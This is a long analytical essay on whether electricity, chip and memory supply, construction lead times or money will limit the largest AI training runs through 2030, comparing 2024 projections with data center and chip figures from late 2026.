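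Pilz and colleagues consider 2 GW in 2028 likely to be feasible, but point out that 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They think the 2 million chips would be available, since that would be between 1% and 27% of a year's production by 2030.

Their case on money is weaker. The $200 billion is for hardware alone, and they estimate another $90 billion for the building. They regard this as compatible with OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate project over four years, but that money is spread over several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the project's total power at just over 9 GW by 2029, across Abilene in Texas and six other American sites. The 2030 supercomputer would need about as much power on one campus as Stargate plans for all seven, and far more money than current plans show for any single site.

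### The projections against the sites of late 2026

Data centers have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues projected. Epoch AI tracks the record for IT power:

| Date | Largest site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
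| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |

New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, overtook Colossus 2 in power capacity on October 19, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). It was still ahead in November in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The lead is too small to be certain, because about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Colossus 2 remains the largest site by computing capacity.

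Pilz and colleagues projected 600 MW for June 2026 and 1 GW for June 2027, including cooling and losses. In June 2026, Colossus 2 already had 946 MW for its computers alone, or at least 1.1 GW for the whole facility at Epoch AI's usual ratios. RAND's figure of "up to 1 GW" for 2028 was also reached early, if one counts a site's capacity rather than the power one run uses.

The sites now under construction would roughly match the projections for 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in May 2028, or about 2.7 GW in all, compared with the 2 GW that Pilz and colleagues projected for that June. However, the record for power at a single site would then be doubling about every 17 months between October 2026 and May 2028, compared with every ten months until then. Some of this slowdown may come from the data, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once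 construction has begun, and a developer that builds quickly could still open a larger one by May 2028.

To reach 9 GW in 2030 from Fairwater's planned size, sites would have to grow about 1.8× a year for two years, which is slower than the recent rate. So the large sites of 2026 don't contradict the 2030 projections. They also don't test the claim that a site of 5 GW or more will be very hard to power, since nobody has come close to building one.

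The power used by training runs has grown more slowly than the capacity of the sites. The largest known run drew only a little over 100 MW in August 2026, according to Poleg, whose dashboard uses Epoch AI's estimates of average power. GPT-6 Astra, which came out the next month, drew around 270 MW if OpenAI used only the chips it disclosed. Growth at EPRI's rates from 100 MW in early 2025 would have reached 350 to 550 MW by September 2026, so even the low end was too high.

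Electricity could still have limited Astra's run even though sites several times larger than the run already existed, because a developer can use only the sites it owns or rents. According to Epoch AI, the Stargate site in Abilene, where OpenAI trained Astra, had 211 MW of IT power in January 2026. That is roughly what 100,000 GB200 chips need, excluding cooling and losses. If OpenAI trained the model early that year, the run may have used all the capacity then in service there.

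In that case the site could have set the size of the run. But electricity may not have set the size of the site, since the buildings or the chips may have been late instead. OpenAI could also have used Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which it shares and which had 321 MW of IT power by October 2025. By November 2026 Abilene had grown to 824 MW, so OpenAI could now run a much larger cluster there.

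### Who holds the view now

Elon Musk stated a strong form of this view in 2026, when he claimed that the industry as a whole would make more chips than it could switch on. If he is right, buying more chips would not increase the world's usable computing capacity without more electricity.

The available totals don't show whether Musk's claim is true. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide reached about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. But it calculates this from chip sales, multiplying the power of the chips by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the data center, so the figure is the power that all those chips would need, whether or not they are running. Testing the claim would require a count of chips in storage, which no company publishes.

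Even if Musk is right, an industry-wide power shortage need not limit the largest run. A developer could give its scarce power to training and serve fewer customers, and would have good reason to if it thought a better model was worth more than the lost sales.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. CSIS takes this as the premise of its analysis, so the statement shows how widely people accept the view but adds little evidence for it. RAND is similarly concerned that if American companies can't find enough power at home, they may build abroad, where other countries could more easily steal their technology.

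Others treat electricity as one constraint among several. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as limits that are tightening in the United States, but observes that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries. Pilz and colleagues limit their claim to single sites, where they expect power to become the main bottleneck. They think companies will respond by spreading runs over several locations.

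AI developers have sometimes forecast much higher demand than outside researchers. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over several connected sites. EPRI noted at the time that this implied much faster growth than the historical trend and that Anthropic had given no concrete plan for such a cluster. Five gigawatts is nearly 20 times the power implied by Astra's disclosed chip count, so the prediction now looks very unlikely to come true by 2027.

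Developers' building plans are better evidence of what they expect. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 projects of over 100 MW announced since 2021. The largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply. They would be unlikely to do this if they expected the grid to connect them in time. These are still proposals, though, and they show only that developers expect a problem with the grid, which they seem to believe money can solve.

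### The objection from the size of the grid

By EPRI's figures, even the 16 GW at the top of its range would take only 1.2% of American generating capacity. Much of this capacity is also idle for long periods. According to S&P Global, coal plants and the more efficient type of gas plant have produced only 50% to 55% of their maximum output over the past decade. On these figures, the country seems to have enough electricity for a training run.

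Epoch AI, which worked on the EPRI projection, has also published an article by four of its researchers on whether the demand can be met. "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" (December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This is consistent with the projection, because demand can grow very quickly and still be met.

People who hold this view reply that yearly averages are the wrong measure, because supply has to match demand at every moment, including the hottest afternoons and the coldest mornings. A new data center that runs around the clock needs firm capacity, meaning power that its supplier can guarantee even at those times. S&P Global estimates that the country has about 70 GW of spare capacity in the hours when supply is tightest, and expects that figure to stay near that level for the next few years.

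Seventy gigawatts of spare capacity nationwide is still several times what the largest run in these projections would need, but it might not be enough for the whole industry. EPRI and Epoch AI estimate that the total power demand of American AI data centers could grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030. The extra 45 GW would use almost two thirds of the spare capacity, before counting any other new demand.

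The spare capacity is also spread over many separate grids, and a cluster can use only the power that reaches its site. According to Works in Progress, PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, could not buy enough generating capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand. A surplus in another region would help a data center there only if power lines could deliver it. This is the strongest part of the reply, and it explains why a developer can wait years for a few gigawatts even though the country has more than a thousand gigawatts of capacity.

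Data centers could avoid part of the problem by using less power when the grid is most strained. Researchers at Duke University calculated that if new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5%, the existing grid could take on nearly 100 GW of extra demand, according to Mother Jones (2025). The average cut would last less than three hours. Over a 90-day training run, 0.5% is about 11 hours of full operation, far less than an extra year spent waiting for a connection. Utilities would have to agree to such terms, and the site would still need a line big enough to carry its full load the rest of the time.

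Two developers have already found 1 GW at one site, so few people dispute that it can be done. The head of NextEra thought a 5 GW site would be hard to find, and the projections show the largest site or run reaching about that size between 2029 and 2030. Whether he is right depends on connection queues, the supply of gas turbines and local opposition. If he is, a developer could still divide the run among several smaller sites. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that such a network in the United States could draw 2 to 45 GW.

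## The view that chip supply and construction time set the pace

A developer with enough money and a large enough power connection still needs chips and a finished building to put them in. A handful of factories make all the advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build. In the short run, spending more mostly changes which company gets the chips and has little effect on how many are made.

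### How long the largest run can outgrow chip production

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the largest training runs have grown about 5× a year. If both rates hold and runs don't get longer, the largest run needs twice as big a share of the world's AI chips each year. That can go on for:

Years left = log(highest share ÷ share now) ÷ log(growth in runs ÷ growth in chip supply)

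The largest training runs still use a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI data centers were running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, assuming chips go into use three months after they are sold. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 1.6% of that total. If this share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in six years.

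In practice the limit would come sooner. Suppose one developer controls a quarter of the world's AI chips and uses half of them for a single 90-day run. That run uses 12.5% of the total, eight times Astra's share, and the formula puts the limit three years away, at about the start of 2029. The limit would be nearly four years away if runs got 15% longer each year, which is within the range EPRI assumed, or about four if chip supply grew 3× a year instead of 2.5×.

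No AI laboratory had close to a quarter of the world's chips at the end of 2025. The table compares Epoch AI's later estimates for five laboratories with the total of 16 million:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
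| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used less than 40%. The rest probably went to other companies' language models, to generating images and video, and to the systems that choose what people see on social media. Some of it was at Google and Meta, where perhaps half of the chips serve Google's cloud customers or products such as Meta's ads instead of the frontier laboratories. The laboratories can outbid many of the other users, and so far they have. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled.

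In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total between them and keep growing at those rates. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, or within three if the world total grows only 2.5× a year. Recent spending suggests that both are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. It is therefore plausible that one laboratory will have a quarter of the world's chips by 2029, although the two can't both keep up this pace for much longer than that.

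Once a developer's share of the chip supply stops rising, its largest run can grow only as fast as that supply. At 2.5× a year, growth would still be much faster than the 1.4× a year that a fixed budget or a fixed power supply would allow. But chip supply grows that fast only because buyers spend about 1.7× as much each year, with better chips providing the rest. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep a laboratory's compute growing 4× a year after its share stops rising.

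The 2.5× figure could also change. Growth was about 6× in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the sales figures. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

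### Why memory is short

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic. HBM is made of stacked dies of ordinary memory (DRAM). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM.

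The memory has to be fast because the logic sits idle until data arrives. All the data must also pass through the edges of the logic die, where space is limited. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that one stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through roughly 13 millimeters of edge. Ordinary DRAM in the same space would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. A chip designer who switched to ordinary memory to avoid the shortage would therefore leave much of the logic idle.

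Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025. The later figure could be from 54% to 73% if every component's cost were at the extreme of its range. HBM's share rose mainly because each chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its earlier H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading American chip designers raised their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

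Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that supply would fall well short of demand "for the foreseeable future", and the head of SK Hynix has said that the shortage could continue until 2030. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, collects these statements. These companies benefit when buyers believe memory is scarce, but their customers are acting as if the shortage is real. According to Epoch AI, some have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines inside them.

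Memory makers didn't build more factories earlier because they were losing money in 2023 and remembered what had happened to their competitors. The industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but most went bankrupt or sold out to rivals after high prices repeatedly led companies to build factories that opened after demand had fallen. CNAS found that TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already begun. Patel expects no significant new memory factories until late 2027 or 2028.

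HBM also competes for silicon wafers with the memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so chip makers can get more HBM only if consumers get much less memory. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

### Chips or power

Logic dies were easier to get than memory in 2025. The four designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12% of advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. When they needed more logic, they could outbid phone makers for it.

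That option is running out as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, whose factories have been full since late 2025. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the bottleneck was his company's wafers and "not the power consumption". According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity to make its own chips, and TSMC offered perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, so this is good evidence that money can't quickly buy more chips.

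Patel thinks that chips will remain the main bottleneck until 2030 and that the American electricity supply will not be a bottleneck. He says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while Amazon has built data centers in eight months. Developers can also choose among many kinds of generator, and the less efficient ones are affordable because power is a small part of the cost of computing.

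By 2028 or 2029 he expects the limit to be the machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. His estimate goes as follows:

- A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, including their memory, needs about 2 million passes of a wafer through an EUV machine.
- One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
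- ASML makes about 70 machines a year and can reach little more than 100 by 2030. The world would then have around 700, enough for 200 GW of chips a year if they made nothing else.

Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 GW a year. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5× a year and their efficiency 1.4×, the electrical power they need will grow 1.8× a year and reach 200 GW in three to four years. The limited number of EUV machines would then keep chip supply from growing at its present rate beyond about 2030. This ceiling is uncertain because Patel leaves out improvements in the machines' speed, and because making chips for phones and computers will also require some of the machines.

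But 200 GW is far more than one training run could use. Even the 16 GW run at the top of EPRI's range for 2030 would take only 8% of a year's chips at that rate. A shortage of EUV machines would limit the industry long before it made such a run impossible, so it would affect the largest run mainly through competition for chips.

Astra is an example of that competition inside a company. Its disclosed chips amounted to about a seventh of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have used many more if it had been willing to take them from its customers and from other research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal discussions were about how to divide up its compute. During a general shortage, using a chip for a training run means giving up more sales and experiments, so a developer may keep a run small even when it owns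 or rents enough chips for a larger one.

CNAS agrees with Patel that chips became the tightest constraint in 2026, after power was the most common one in 2024 and 2025. Its evidence comes largely from executives, some of whom want their suppliers to expand, and from SemiAnalysis, so it adds only limited independent support. The executives also don't all describe the same limit. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. Elon Musk claimed in 2026 that the industry would make more chips than it could switch on, but he also said that year that his companies must "hit the chip wall or make a fab". Sam Altman's statement that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" may be the most accurate description.

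A shortage of one input can lead to a shortage of another. A developer that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, as CNAS points out. Chip makers then have less reason to expand, so there can be too few chips once the power is available.

### Why larger clusters take longer

Construction time could slow growth even if no resource ran out. That is the argument of Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025. The lead time is the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, and it grows with the size of the investment because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build:

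| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

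Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of delay. The longer delay would not slow growth if developers placed their orders earlier, so Epoch AI's argument also depends on returns being uncertain. Investors won't spend hundreds of billions of dollars without a better idea of the returns, so they expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns before they pay for the next.

Suppose a developer always waits for one cluster to open before ordering another ten times as large. With a lead time of two years, the developer's compute grows 3.2× a year. With a lead time of three years it grows 2.2× a year, and with four and a half years it grows 1.7×.

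Epoch AI applies the argument to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. On that trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and longer lead times push the date to about 2035. The size of this delay is open to question. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so an extra year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. The five-year delay depends on the waits accumulating from step to step. (The article's own caveats also mention eight months for each tenfold increase, and call four months plausible.)

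Events since then support the lead times better than the slowdown. Epoch AI now finds that developers can build a gigawatt site in about 2.1 years, at the short end of the range in the table. But exceptions are common. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana was one of the article's examples of a long project, with completion expected in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as much as any site today.

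Spending has not slowed either. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, compared with the article's trend of 2.2×. Large sites open one building at a time, so developers start earning before a project is complete and can wait to decide on later buildings. Developers also commit money early. Patel says that much of Google's 2026 capital spending goes to data centers for 2027 and deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

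The record for computing capacity at one site may soon grow more slowly. It would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028, doubling every 11 months, compared with every seven months in Epoch AI's measurements so far. Another site could still beat Hyperion, but Epoch AI would probably know about it already, because a typical gigawatt site opening in January 2028 would have been under construction since the end of 2025. The slowdown would fit the lead-time argument, but a shortage of chips or grid connections could also cause it.

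The argument is strongest for the companies that have to build furthest ahead. TSMC and the memory makers held back in 2023 and 2024 because they couldn't tell whether demand would last. Anthropic was also cautious. Patel recalls its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that he didn't want to risk bankruptcy by ordering compute for revenue that might not come. Then Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it had too few chips to serve its customers. It rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

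### How a shortage of chips looks like a shortage of money

An older chip normally gets cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive. By Patel's figures, an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years. If buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, it would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. Instead, some AI laboratories have signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year.

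Grok 4's training run took 246 million H100-hours, which would cost about $250 million at $1 an hour and about $590 million at $2.40. At the higher price, a developer with $250 million would have to cut the run by more than half, and money would seem to be the limit. More money would let that developer complete the full run, but if every developer had more money, they would bid up the price of the same chips, and the total number available for training would hardly change until new factories opened.

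Chip rental prices help show whether money or chip supply is the limit. If developers were running out of money, they would rent fewer chips and prices would fall. In 2026 prices rose while manufacturers sold everything they could make, which points to a shortage of chips. How much the higher prices affect a developer depends on its contracts. Patel says OpenAI rents most of its compute on five-year terms, so it still pays older, lower prices for much of it, while a company that needs chips at short notice pays the current rate.

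High prices also give chip makers a reason to expand, and much of the new memory capacity should open in 2027 and 2028. If AI revenue is still growing quickly by then, the additional chips will let runs grow faster. If it isn't, manufacturers will have the surplus they feared, rents will fall, and developers' budgets will again limit the size of their runs.

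## The view that growth can continue to 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, is the most thorough attempt to find out whether shortages of power or chips would hold back the largest training runs this decade. Training compute was then growing about 4× a year. Epoch's researchers estimated how much compute the largest runs would use by 2030 at that rate, and whether electric power, chip production, training data or signal delays between chips would prevent runs of that size.

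"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?", a 2024 report from Epoch AI, concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, so the growth trend could continue until then. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, which in turn used 10,000 times as much as the run behind GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. The report projected that power would limit training runs first, followed by chips.

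### How much power the run would need

The calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

1. Meta used 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, they needed 27 MW.
2. Six years of growth at 4.1× a year takes Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to about 2 × 10^29, roughly 5,000 times as much.
3. The computation that chips perform per watt had improved 28% a year since 2010. By 2030 they would be about 4 times as efficient.
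4. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double the computation per watt.
5. Training runs had lengthened by 20% a year. Over six years that makes them 3 times as long, or about 216 days instead of 72.

Together, the improvements reduce the power needed by a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. A run 5,000 times larger than Llama's therefore needs about 200 times as much power (5,000 ÷ 24), or about 6 GW.

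Longer runs spread the same energy consumption over more days, so this factor of 3 depends on developers being willing to wait. Elsewhere in the same report, Epoch AI doubts that runs will exceed six months while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their current rate. A six-month run would need nearly 7 GW.

### How much power the run could get

Epoch AI thought a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data center was near the low end of that range. OpenAI and Microsoft's Stargate campus, which press reports said was being planned and might need 5 GW by 2030, was at the high end. For comparison, the nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest concentration in the country, together had 5 GW of peak capacity. Local utilities' plans implied about 10 GW there by 2030, and Epoch AI thought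 a single campus was unlikely to exceed that.

Even 5 GW is slightly too little power for the run above. A campus that size would have to run for more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and in 100 days it would reach about 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

A developer could get more power by dividing the run among several sites, which Epoch AI judged technically feasible. It estimated the power available to such a network in four steps:

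1. American data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growing 15% a year, they would have 90 GW by 2030.
2. Work other than AI took about 37 GW. Growing 8% a year, it would take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023.
3. The leading company would have 33% of the AI capacity. This was Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024.
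4. That company would devote up to 80% of its capacity to training when it began a large run.

Multiplying 30 GW by 33% and 80% gives 8 GW, about a third more than the run needs. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

The central estimate is sensitive to the assumed growth rate because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 GW would be left for AI, and the largest run would get about 3 GW. At 20% a year, AI would have nearly 60 GW and the largest run about 16 GW.

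The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that developers should spend about as much compute serving a generation of models as they spent training it. If training compute quadruples each year, serving last year's models takes one unit of compute for every four that go into training new ones. This split leaves no compute for experiments, which in practice use a large share of developers' chips.

### The other limits

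Epoch AI converted each supply estimate into the largest run it would allow in 2030, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months:

| Limit | Largest run, 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Signal delays (latency) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

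The run would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months. Epoch AI's median estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would be enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that manufacturers would make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and that new chips would be faster. It expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit how fast chip production could grow.

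Data is the most uncertain limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, and adding images, video and audio gives the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens for training. Latency is the most distant limit. The steps of a training run must follow one another, so beyond some point adding chips no longer increases the amount of computation done in a given time.

The ranges for power and chips overlap so much that it is far from certain which would limit training first. Power came first partly because Epoch AI conservatively assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were forecasting, though it noted that power "may be more malleable" than chip production.

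### What the estimate leaves out

Epoch AI estimated what a developer could do if it tried. It did not assess whether anyone would pay for such a run, though it briefly discussed what might persuade investors. It estimated that the hardware for a three-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or about $100 billion if the run lasted six months.

That price now looks low. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, 6 GW of data centers would cost about $180 billion, including the buildings. The 6 GW figure assumes a training run of about seven months.

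Spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI thought investors would sustain this growth if new models earned enough, for example if one like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly more than three times that by September 2026, although it came from several models.

Epoch AI based its case for larger investments on the value of automation. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do much of their work would justify investing trillions. In an appendix, Epoch AI calculated that people should be willing to give up 26% of their consumption every year to get full automation in 20 years instead of 30. It called its assumptions aggressive, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that consumption becomes infinite once automation arrives. The calculation also measures the benefit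 to a whole society, while a company that borrows to build a cluster can repay its lenders only from the part of that benefit it can charge for.

Willingness to pay matters because a determined buyer might reach this scale much sooner. Epoch AI later argued that a US government project pooling private companies' chips could carry out a run of this size by the end of 2027, even allowing for power constraints.

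### The 2024 inputs in late 2026

| Input | Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of US data center capacity | 15% a year | Projections of 13% to 27% a year |
| US capacity for AI | 30 GW in 2030 | 5 to 15 GW in 2025; forecasts of 50 GW by 2028 or 2030 |
| AI's share of US capacity | One third in 2030 | Perhaps a quarter at the end of 2025 |
| Largest campus | 1 to 5 GW in 2030 | 1.2 GW now, 2.7 GW planned for 2028 |
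| Chip efficiency | 28% better each year | 26% to 40% better each year |
| 8-bit training | Standard by 2030 | Apparently standard already |
| Length of a run | 216 days in 2030 | About 100 days in 2025 |
| Share of capacity used for training | 80% | About a third |

The range for overall growth comes from a projection backed by the US Department of Energy and reported in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and are projected to use 325 to 580 by 2028. Epoch AI's 15% is close to the bottom of the growth range.

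The power capacity of AI data centers has probably grown faster than Epoch AI projected in 2024. That projection implied about 6.5 GW in the United States at the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that the world total was around 30 GW at that time. If half of that was in the United States, as its researchers have assumed elsewhere, American capacity was about 15 GW. However, the 30 GW estimate is based on chip sales, and as recently as August 2025 Epoch AI estimated American AI capacity at only 5 GW.

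It is therefore unclear how far ahead of the 2024 path the country is, but the forecasts have risen. EPRI and Epoch AI expected more than 50 GW by 2030, and Anthropic expected at least 50 GW by 2028.

The campus estimate has held. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed the low end in 2026, four years early, and by Epoch AI's figures five American campuses should each have more than 1.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2028. The high end of 5 GW is less certain because it relied heavily on reports about Stargate, which became a project of seven separate sites.

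The assumption about training has proved the least accurate. By August 2025, Epoch AI thought developers were dividing their power about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. In its 2026 overview of AI energy use, it reported that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research computing costs at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. These figures are averages over many months, so a developer could still use most of its chips for one run for a short time. Judging by the chips it disclosed, OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-6 Astra.

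The 33% share was also high for a single laboratory. OpenAI has 11% of the world's AI chips, which would be 22% of American capacity if all its chips were in the United States and the country had half the world total. If AI capacity reaches 50 GW in 2030 and a laboratory with a 22% share uses 80% of that share for training, its largest run would get about 9 GW, much the same as in the 2024 estimate. If only a third of the share goes to training, the run would get less than 4 GW.

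Hardware has reduced the electricity needed per computation faster than expected. Nvidia's figures for its Rubin chips imply about 12 times as much 8-bit computation per watt as an H100 site achieves in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI had allowed for a factor of 8 by 2030 from better chips and lower precision together. Developers may not get as close to Rubin's peak speed as they did to the H100's, but two thirds of the implied gain would still match the forecast four years early.

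The length of future runs is still a guess. A typical frontier run of about 100 days in 2025 was slightly longer than the 2024 path implied, but developers have good reasons not to double that by 2030. Changing these inputs in the original calculation gives:

| Assumptions | Power for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| As in 2024 | 6 GW |
| Chips improve 40% a year | 3 GW |
| Runs last 100 days | 12 GW |
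| Both changes | 6.5 GW |

So the 6 GW estimate survives if both happen, because more efficient chips make up for shorter runs.

The chip estimate has also held up well. Its assumptions imply that the computing power of new chips would grow between 1.9× and 2.9× a year, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the world's total keeps growing at that rate, a developer with the share assumed in 2024 would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training by about the middle of 2029. Epoch AI was wrong about one detail, since it didn't expect TSMC to run short of wafers.

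The largest training runs are roughly on the 2024 trend. At 4.1× a year from Llama 3.1, the largest run would reach about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, and Astra's disclosed chips imply between 8 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra falls short only of the faster trend of 5× a year that Epoch AI measured later. Compute would have to grow between 3.1× and 3.7× a year from Astra's level for the largest run to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

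### Whether American power is the obstacle it seems

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI named electricity as the first limit on growth, but by December 2025 four of them were arguing that people overstate the American power problem.

Much of the evidence for this case was already in the 2024 report. An H100 cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needed, while a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Even with carbon capture, paying for the plants and nine months of their electricity would have added only about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030 because it thought chips would get cheaper faster than they got more efficient. Price and efficiency have since improved at about the same rate, so 20% may be the better estimate.

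The United States has also built power plants at this scale before. It added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year, and the 2030 run would need about a quarter of that yearly average.

The main reply is that the United States has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to data centers, a point Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) also makes. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* describes a timing gap between AI companies, which plan around product releases, and utilities, which plan around permits and construction. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, and waits for gas turbines have grown to nearly seven years.

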